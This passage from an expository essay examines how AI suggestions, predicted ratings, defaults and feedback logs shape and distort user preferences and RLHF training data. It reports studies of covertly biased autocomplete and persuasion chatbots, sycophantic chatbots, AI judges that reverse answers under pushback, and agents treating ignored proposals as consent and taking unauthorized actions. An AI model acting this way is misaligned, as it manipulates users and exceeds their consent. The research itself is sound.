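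When a notice says plainly that the assistant placed the order, the evidence suggests that no preference forms through choice. The computer's picks did not change how much people liked a vacation place, and most people who were openly given a face they had rejected stayed with their original choice. But these results come from a few dozen people, and finding no effect in such small groups is weak evidence that there is none. More experiments show that people's preferences can change when they falsely believe they made a choice, but most of those experiments used deception to create that belief.

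A user could come to hold such a belief without being deceived. A user who approves a draft order from A has, like the blind choosers, pressed a button to select something without comparing it with anything else. Nakamura and Kawabata's participants were influenced by their button presses even after learning that the choices were random, so knowing that the assistant prepared the draft may not prevent the effect. None of these experiments tested the approval of a draft, but approving one seems more likely to make a user prefer the assistant's choice than receiving an order they didn't ask for.

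The user who leaves everything to the assistant also doesn't weigh the options. On any one Friday this probably makes little difference, since the shifts that Simon and colleagues observed faded quickly. It could matter more over many Fridays, because the user gets no practice at comparing A with B. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded from their experiments with unpleasant noises that practice with hard choices helps people form stable preferences.

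The results for faces and lotteries only partly apply to choosing dinner. Participants had never seen the faces and had little reason to care about them afterward, so a small hint about their own taste could affect their preferences. In the lotteries, the screen displayed every prize and probability, so participants had almost nothing to infer. The Friday user knows both restaurants but may never have decided how much spicy food matters compared with speed. A mistaken belief about who chose should therefore influence this user less than it influenced people judging faces, though perhaps more than it would influence someone comparing lotteries.

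Dinner also differs from both because the user eats it. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci, in which experience with a chosen option reduced the extra liking people gained by choosing it. People continued to undervalue the option they had rejected. If restaurants work the same way, A's cooking will soon matter more to the user than who ordered it. But a user who thinks they turned B down could go on underrating it as long as the assistant keeps ordering from A.

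## How a prediction can change the preference it predicts

A prediction can change what a user wants only if it reaches them, and most predictions are useful only because they do. A film service displays the rating it expects the user to give, a writing tool finishes their sentence, and a food app suggests a restaurant or places the order unless they cancel. These influences start while the user is still deciding, earlier than the effect described in the previous section, in which people may come to like what they have chosen.

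### Predicted ratings

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating a person then gives. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a number, either 1.5 or 4.5, that the researchers had made up and presented as the system's prediction of their own rating.

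People who saw the high prediction before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low prediction and 3.22 for those who saw none. The prediction had about the same effect on people who saw it only after watching (3.43 compared with 2.88).

The effect on people who had finished watching is hard to explain as a change in how much they enjoyed the comedy. The prediction seems to have influenced them as they turned a general impression into a star rating. If people construct their preferences when asked, as Slovic thinks, the prediction helped form theirs. A skeptic could reply that it changed only what they reported, not how much they liked the episode. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this line of research, reports that displayed recommendations also shift how much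 people will pay. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to star ratings, although naming a price also requires people to come up with a number.

In the second experiment, which used a working recommender system, 197 people each watched an episode of a show they had not seen before. Some saw the system's real prediction, some saw one that the researchers had raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the real prediction among people who saw a raised one and 0.12 stars below it among those who saw a lowered one. People who saw the real prediction gave almost the same ratings as people who saw none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star that the researchers added to or subtracted from a prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 stars.

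This pull makes a system look more accurate than it is. If a system predicts four stars for a joke that the user would otherwise have given three, it is wrong by one star. If seeing the prediction first raises the user's rating by 0.35, they give the joke 3.35 stars, and the recorded error shrinks to 0.65. According to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, such ratings also make later recommendations worse because the system learns from them.

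The effect depended on how much people trusted the system. When the researchers described it as an early test version with tentative guesses, the gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the reduction suggests that people were responding to more than the presence of a number.

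### Finished sentences

A writing assistant that completes a sentence predicts what the writer is about to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

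People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The effect was largest among people who wrote quickly, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

Everyone then answered a survey, in which 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The shifts in opinion were small in both directions (0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations). Because the survey came soon after the writing, the experiment cannot show whether they lasted.

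Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Among people who already agreed with that side, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most people also denied that the assistant had influenced their argument.

Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments on more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 people took part, some of whom wrote without suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who did not. People who accepted none of the suggestions moved too. They can't have inferred their opinion from words they had let the assistant write, so reading the suggestions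 must have been enough to influence them.

### What comes to mind first

Query theory may explain how a suggestion can change a preference without giving the user any new information. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson propose that people work out what they prefer by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling the answers, usually without being aware of it. They might first ask what is good about one option, then what is good about the other. The order matters because recalling one set of reasons temporarily makes competing reasons harder to recall.

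In experiments that Stephen Hoch published in the 1980s, people listed reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, with some starting on one list and some on the other. They came up with more reasons for whichever side they considered first, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy it. When Hoch left some time between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence instead.

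In the dinner example, the user gets a message at six o'clock suggesting restaurant A. They first think of A's spicy noodles and the good meal they had there last week, which makes it harder to remember that B delivers faster. Without the message, they might have started with how hungry they were, thought of B's faster delivery and chosen B. The message contained nothing false and nothing they didn't already know. If Hoch's result applies here, a user who reads the message and decides an hour later might not favor A.

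Even a neutral question can affect behavior. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who answered one question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one over the following months.

Writers who use AI suggestions describe something close to what query theory predicts. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. The suggestions often appeared while people were still searching for an idea, and they stopped searching and read the suggestions instead. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because none of them was wrong. Rejected suggestions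 also influenced the writing, because some people argued against them and so stayed on the assistant's topic.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the positive assistant wrote more about connecting with others around the world, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so this difference must come from the suggestions. In any single session, though, it is hard to tell whether the suggestion or the writer introduced a topic, because the assistant was continuing what the writer had typed.

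This evidence for query theory is indirect, because the study did not count the reasons that came to people's minds or record their order. Still, the writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, so they plainly spent time judging its ideas that they would otherwise have spent looking for their own.

### When warnings help

Warning people that a suggestion might influence them may not help them correct for it. Researchers told some participants in the 2026 autocomplete experiments that the AI was biased, either before or after they wrote. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

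Warnings work better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that AI systems can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. In the second of two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

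How much a warning reduces persuasion depends heavily on what it reveals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 adults in the UK. Without a notice, a persuasive chatbot moved people's support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

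Flattery seems harder to resist. In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it a little less, but had no detectable effect on how sure they were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. The title slightly overstates the result, because the data are compatible with labels making people less sure they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. That would be a modest benefit, but larger than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

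Perhaps a warning helps most when people can recognize an argument as someone else's and answer it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more. An autocomplete suggestion gives users less to argue with, because it appears as the rest of their own sentence. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and Ibrahim and colleagues' labels did not change that feeling. The experiments also differed in topics, AI models and warnings, so any of those differences could explain the results instead.

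It also helps to have something to check the AI against. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with advice from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. A warning about errors and bias made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI, even though the correct answer was visible on the screen. A user choosing between two restaurants they like equally well has no correct answer to check the AI's advice against.

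This suggests that an anticipatory assistant's wording matters. "You'll want A tonight" presents a guess as knowledge about the user. "You often order from A, but I can't tell what you want tonight" is closer to the tentative wording that weakened the effect of the predicted ratings. The wording makes little difference, though, if the user reads only the restaurant's name.

### Defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing, so an assistant that orders from A and allows ten minutes to cancel has turned its prediction into a default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would turn an even split between two options into about 77% to 23% in favor of the default.

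Researchers disagree about how far to trust such averages, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across defaults and other "nudges", which change how options are presented but leave all of them available. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* and estimated the average at 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they could not determine whether there was an average effect.

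Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely from study to study, so some defaults may work even though the average effect is near zero. The near-zero average and the wide variation make 0.68 a poor estimate of the effect of an assistant's dinner order. That effect probably depends on how much users care and how easily they can cancel.

Even a powerful default may not change preferences. A user who misses the notice may eat the default meal without becoming any more inclined to choose A next week.

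### When either prediction looks correct

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Their definitions use a model with adjustable settings θ. When someone puts the model into use, people respond to its predictions, and the data then follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case z, and E stands for the average over cases. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that result from its own use:

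θ_opt = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

A performatively stable model only has to be the best one for the data that it has already brought about:

θ_stable = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_stable)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

In the first formula, changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. In the second, the data stay fixed while the developer compares other models on them. A developer who retrains a stable model on its own data will therefore get the same model back, even if a different one would do better once people had responded to it.

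In the dinner example, the user picks restaurant A on 55% of Fridays and restaurant B on 45% when the assistant makes no suggestion. A suggestion raises the named restaurant's share by 20 percentage points.

| What the assistant suggests | User picks A | User picks B | How often the suggestion matches the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 45% | – |
| A | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 35% | 65% | 65% |

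Whether the assistant always suggests A or always suggests B, its records show a user who usually wants the option it suggests. Both policies are stable, because retraining on the records from either one would confirm the prediction that produced them. But always suggesting A is optimal, because it is wrong 25% of the time, while always suggesting B is wrong 35% of the time.

An assistant could easily get stuck on the wrong restaurant. Suppose it makes no suggestions for ten Fridays while it records the user's choices, and then suggests whichever restaurant the user picked more often. By chance, about one in four users with these habits will have picked B more often. For those users, the assistant suggests B from then on, they pick B 65% of the time, and the records appear to confirm its prediction.

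Suggesting B is stable here whenever the suggestion adds more than five points, which is enough to lift B above 50%. More generally, if the user picks their usual favorite with probability p, a suggestion of the other option becomes self-confirming once it adds more than

p − 0.5

The weaker a user's preference, the smaller the push needed to change it. Premise 2, that people often have no ranking until they deliberate, is best supported when the options are about equally good, so the users it describes are also the easiest to mispredict without anyone noticing. The change also depends on the size of the push. A default with an effect of 0.68 standard deviations would add far more than five points, while one with an effect of 0.04 would add less than two.

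Accuracy can't reveal the mistake because it combines the user's own inclination with the effect of the suggestion. The assistant could score 65% with this user, who leans toward A but gives in to suggestions of B, or with someone who picks B 65% of the time whatever the assistant suggests.

To separate the two, a developer could withhold the suggestion on randomly chosen Fridays. For a single user, though, detecting a difference between 55% and 75% with reasonable confidence would take about 85 Fridays with the suggestion and 85 without, or more than three years. Combining data from many users would be much faster, but it would show only how suggestible users are on average.

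Choosing assistants by their accuracy also favors those that make their users more predictable. Without further information, an assistant that silently predicts A for this user will be right 55% of the time. If it suggests A, it can be right 75% of the time. If it orders from A before the user has thought about dinner, and nobody can cancel the order, its prediction that the user will eat A's food is almost always right. A developer who compared the three versions on accuracy alone would choose the last, even without a commercial incentive to influence users.

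The same pressure applies over longer periods. If months of suggestions raised how often the user chose A unaided from 55% to 70%, and each suggestion still added 20 points, the assistant would be right 90% of the time. It would be more accurate because the user's habits had narrowed, without having learned more about what the user likes.

A developer could remove this advantage by scoring predictions only on evenings when the user did not see them. The assistant that predicts A would then score 55%, and the one that predicts B would score 45%. These scores are lower, but they rank the restaurants correctly by the user's unaided choices.

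The example does not yet show whether the user's preferences have changed. A suggestion can make the user 20 points more likely to choose A on the evening it appears and have no effect a week later. Testing whether the effect lasts would again require switching the assistant off for a few weeks and checking whether the user goes back to choosing A 55% of the time.

### Friends, menus and shops

This reasoning may seem to rule out too much, because if influenced preferences did not count, people would have hardly any that did. A friend who says "let's get noodles" also changes what you feel like eating. Every menu has to list something first, and shops put what they want to sell at eye level.

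This objection shows that influence alone does not make an assistant misaligned. Influence may even be an advantage. Someone who has ordered from the same two restaurants for a year might be glad of a suggestion that leads them to a third. And a suggestion cannot override a user's ranking of A and B if the user had not ranked them.

People can allow for influence better when they know its purpose. Diners know that a waiter is trying to sell the special, so they can discount his enthusiasm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people resisted a chatbot far better once they knew its instructions. A prediction is harder to discount because it appears to be information about the user. People who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 stars seem to have treated it as information, since it had much less effect when the researchers described the system as unreliable.

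The other difference is that an assistant may learn from a choice it influenced. If it suggests A and the user orders A, it may treat its own influence as evidence about what the user prefers, and suggest A with more confidence next time. A friend who talks you into noodles does not usually conclude that you had wanted them all along, and a printed menu does not change because you ordered the first dish on it.

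For years, online shops have arranged their products differently for each customer and counted the resulting sales as proof that they understood what the customer wanted. The objection is right that assistants are not unique in this respect, but there is reason to doubt the shops' evidence too, because the arrangement may have influenced what the customer bought.

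## Learning preferences from behaviour and feedback

An old way to learn people's preferences is to infer that someone who picked A when they could have had B prefers A. Shops do this when they treat sales as proof of what customers want. Assistants that learn from their users' orders do it too, as do developers who train chatbots on people's judgments of which response is better. The inference depends on assumptions about the person choosing. It also requires that the person made a choice, which is not always true once an assistant starts acting before they do.

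### From choices to scores

In economics, a revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s. Suppose a user picks restaurant A over B, and B over a third restaurant, C. Their choices fit the ranking A, B, C if they also pick A over C, but fit no fixed ranking if they pick C over A. To infer what the user wants from such a ranking, the observer has to assume that people choose what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept this assumption as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that people who miss a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

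Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward function, which scores what it does, and searches for behavior that earns a high score. The inverse method starts from a person's behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. For example, if a user walks past B in the rain to reach A, A's food is probably worth more to them than staying dry. People make mistakes, so a common version assumes noisy rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but sometimes choose a worse one.

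Chatbot developers make a similar assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give each response a score r, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing A is 50%, and it rises toward 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If someone picks A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41; at 90%, it is about 2.20. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

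Of these methods, only inverse reinforcement learning openly assumes that a person has a reward function before choosing and tries to maximize it. A revealed preference can simply summarize consistent choices, so it describes equally well a person who consults a stored ranking and one who works out the same answer each time. The Bradley-Terry formula is also neutral about whether the preference existed before the choice, if it is used only to describe how often people pick A over B on a particular screen.

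But developers use the scores to train systems that will face other prompts, users and circumstances. Doing so assumes that different annotators, wordings and contexts should yield interchangeable scores, which Wu (2026) calls method-independence in *Aligning to Illusions*. Method-independence is a demanding version of procedure invariance, which people violate when they choose one bet but set a higher price on the other.

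Learning from behavior still has an advantage over asking people what matters to them. In the email study by Lai and colleagues, 66% of participants mentioned urgency when they looked back on their choices, although urgency had made no overall difference to those choices. Only 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing mentioned it. Lai and colleagues conclude that writing assistants should learn from behavior instead of surveys. But their participants compared descriptions of emails before any assistant had drafted a reply. The result therefore supports learning from free choices, but provides little evidence about learning from drafts that users left in place.

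### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much behavior could reveal if an observer had unlimited data. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Together the two produce the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation:

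p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a person's behavior, π, is compatible with any reward function, because a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants can be paired with any of them. The observer in their model already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help.

Suppose a user orders from A on 60 of 100 Fridays and from B on the other 40. Each explanation below predicts exactly that record. The first three correspond to extreme cases in the proof, and the last is one a friend of the user might suggest.

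| What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| Whatever they ordered that Friday | Always picks what they want |
| Whatever they did not order that Friday | Always picks what they don't want |
| Neither restaurant more than the other | Follows a fixed pattern regardless |
| A every Friday | Gives in to B's advertisements on 40 Fridays |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, as scientists often do with competing explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The extreme explanations are among the shortest, because each needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and reliably fails to get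 it.

A realistic explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation takes a single character.

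People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. For example, someone who sees a man drop his dinner assumes he did not want it on the floor. A developer can build such assumptions into an assistant, so the result does not rule out learning from behavior, but more data cannot replace the assumptions. Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behavior, and people's judgments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

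The third explanation in the table is a precise version of premise 2, that people often have no ranking until they deliberate. Behavior alone can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Experiments on preference reversals provide evidence about it only because the researchers also assume that a person with a ranking would express the same one however they were asked.

### Sixty Fridays that look like ninety

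These difficulties arise even when people choose freely. An assistant that acts first adds another, because its own actions enter the record.

Suppose a user, left alone, would choose restaurant A on 60 of 100 Fridays and restaurant B on the other 40. The assistant orders from A every Friday. The user keeps the order on the 60 Fridays when they would have chosen A. On the other 40, they switch to B 10 times and eat A's food 30 times. The log now contains 90 orders from A, although the user's preferences have not changed.

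If the user would choose the assistant's restaurant with probability p, and corrects a share c of the mismatches, the share of the log that goes to the assistant's restaurant is

1 − c(1 − p)

The result depends heavily on which restaurant the assistant happened to pick.

| What the assistant does | Orders from A | Orders from B | A's lead in Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
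| Always orders from A | 90 | 10 | 2.20 |
| Always orders from B | 15 | 85 | −1.73 |

A reward model that treats every logged order as a choice would estimate a strong preference for either A or B, when the user only slightly prefers A. Predictions can also influence what people choose, but this error would occur even if they didn't.

A developer who knew that the user corrects a quarter of mismatches could infer 40 mismatches from 10 corrections, but the log doesn't show the correction rate. Ten corrections could also come from a user who would choose A 90 times and corrects every mismatch, or from one who would choose B 80 times and corrects only one mismatch in eight. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the developer can't tell from the log whether the user wanted A or just didn't object to it.

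Throwing out the uncorrected orders makes the estimate worse, because the ten deliberate choices that remain are all for B, and a model trained only on those would predict that the user never wants A. Orders that the user places before the assistant acts would show the 60 directly, but there are none if the assistant always acts first.

Developers can instead model why people accept things. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) does this for design tasks in which a user accepts or rejects changes proposed by an AI system. In its model, the user weighs the improvement against a penalty that grows with the size of the change, because big changes take effort to evaluate and people tend to stick with what they have. An assistant can then account for users who may have rejected a good proposal because it was too much trouble to judge.

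In the dinner example, the feedback is biased toward acceptance because canceling takes effort, and the amount of effort varies from day to day. Xuan and colleagues suggest that assistants should try to find out whether someone who ignored a suggestion was uninterested or just busy, for example walking somewhere or talking to a friend.

Some existing assistants make the cruder mistake of recording their own ideas as the user's. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 160 invented scenarios. In one, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking with the user. The user agrees in one version and moves on without answering in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and check with the user in the second. Running on a Qwen model, the personal agent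 Hermes handled both versions correctly in 21% of such pairs, and another agent, OpenJarvis, did so in 13%.

The agents' memories help explain the failures. When agents kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and the underlying model. The conversations were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often this happens to real users. But real conversations offer many chances for this error. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly.

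Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a ledger of who proposed each arrangement and whether the user accepted it, along with a check before any consequential action. In one set-up, this cut unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%. A similar ledger for the Friday orders would record "assistant ordered from A, user did not object" instead of "user chose A". The developer still wouldn't know how often the user wanted B, but would no longer count 30 unwanted dinners as evidence for A.

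### Swapping the answers of paid annotators

Reward models for chatbots learn largely from paid annotators, who compare responses to questions that other people asked. Wu tested whether these annotators would notice if someone changed their choices, using a trick like the one in the original choice blindness experiments with photographs.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed them a response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of those pages, it was actually the response they had rejected. Only 18 of the 200 explanations for swapped responses (9%) said that something was wrong, and 39 people reported none of their four swaps.

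Some participants had noticed more than they wrote down. Nine people who had reported nothing described the switch in a questionnaire afterward. The explanations also suggest that many still had their original choice in mind:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the response was the wrong one | 9% |
| Details of the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
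| Details of the swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

AI models did the initial sorting, which Wu then checked by hand. If the sorting is roughly right, people adopted the other response's content in about a fifth of cases, which is still a lot but far less than 91%.

The experiment shows that annotators are bad at catching errors when someone presents their answers back to them. It doesn't show that 91% of the labels in training data are wrong, because ordinary labeling records a choice when the annotator makes it, before anyone could swap it. Wu describes one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

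An anticipatory assistant presents the user with an outcome and treats silence as agreement, so its log is more like the swapped pages than ordinary labeling.

Developers who distrust human annotators can use AI models as judges, but Wu found weaknesses there too. Fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025 chose between two responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Many of the models that objected seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons. When Wu had the models answer without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 51.7%, though six models still almost always objected.

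Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an AI judge that changes its answer just because the person asking disagrees would not solve the problem of annotators who do not object.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

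Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by training two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons, with some of the labels randomly reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on clean test data by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

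Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability q, and a random share s of the labels gets reversed. The share of labels that favor A is then

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

Suppose 80% of labels would favour A over B, but 30% of all labels are reversed at random. A still wins 62% of the time. The reward model still ranks A above B, so it is as accurate on this pair as before, but A's lead in the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Random reversals don't change which option the majority of labels favour, as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

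The assistant that always orders from B makes errors that all favor B, so they can reverse the user's ranking instead of just weakening it. If the user prefers A by 60 to 40, randomly flipping 30% of the log would leave A ahead by 54 to 46, but the one-sided error puts B ahead by 85 to 15. Collecting more of the same data averages out random errors but not one-sided ones, so a model trained on it becomes more confident in the biased result.

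Labeling errors can do more harm in some comparisons than in others, even when they don't favor a particular side. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which a reward model scored the two responses closest, the training signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People are also most likely to construct a preference on the spot when two responses are close, so the labels that strongly affect the reward model may be the least stable.

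A reward model's own scores may not reveal that it is damaged. Wu had each model pick the best of up to 64 chatbot responses, then scored the picks with a model trained on unaltered labels. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which response people preferred. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought it was working.

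### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations, unlike reversed labels, never reflected anyone's view. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when interviewers asked people the same political questions months apart, the earlier and later answers to several questions were only weakly related. Many people seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

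Ghafouri and colleagues place annotations on a range from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences, which contain the most. Constructed preferences lie in between because they reflect real considerations but depend on which ones come to mind. Some ratings fall outside this range because the task went wrong, for example when an annotator misread the response.

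To classify an annotation, the researchers propose checking whether it stays the same when it should. An annotator can rate the same item again weeks later, rate a reworded version, see two responses in the opposite order, or answer several questions about the same underlying value. But two annotators could pass every test even though their ratings measure different things, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

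The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses up to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt two ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged what caused each difference.

| Judged to be | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
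| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 54 and 87 |
| Failure of the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt: 1 and 47 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, which are only a subset of all ratings. The sorting also relies on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real opinion about a greeting. An annotator might sincerely give a polite "Hi there!" a high score after reading several rude responses and a lower one after several excellent responses, which would be a constructed preference rather than a non-attitude.

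It is unclear how common such inconsistencies are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of 683 closely matched pairs of ratings in PRISM differed by at least 15 points, but the figure was 55% in a robustness check with about 44,000 pairs.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. It included three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. Rewording a request changed a person's rating by 15 points or less in 71% of 281 comparisons, but by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that the researchers considered equivalent.

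Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much the annotator's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. On average, the less consistent half rated requests 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

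This result matters for anyone training a safety filter, but it is hard to interpret. The simulated panels had only five annotators, so even removing annotators at random would change the verdict in some close cases. Drawing only on the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only on the less consistent half changed it on 11. The more consistent annotators were also stricter. Removing the others could reduce noise, but it could also exclude people who judge each request on its details and tend to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

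Screening annotators in advance would not help much, because age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Repeating some questions is more promising, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers can then give unstable answers less weight instead of discarding them, as *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) does with people's judgments of what a robot should do.

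### Changing the people instead of the formula

If people don't answer the way a learning formula assumes, researchers usually look for a better formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people expressed their values in their answers, without changing the values themselves.

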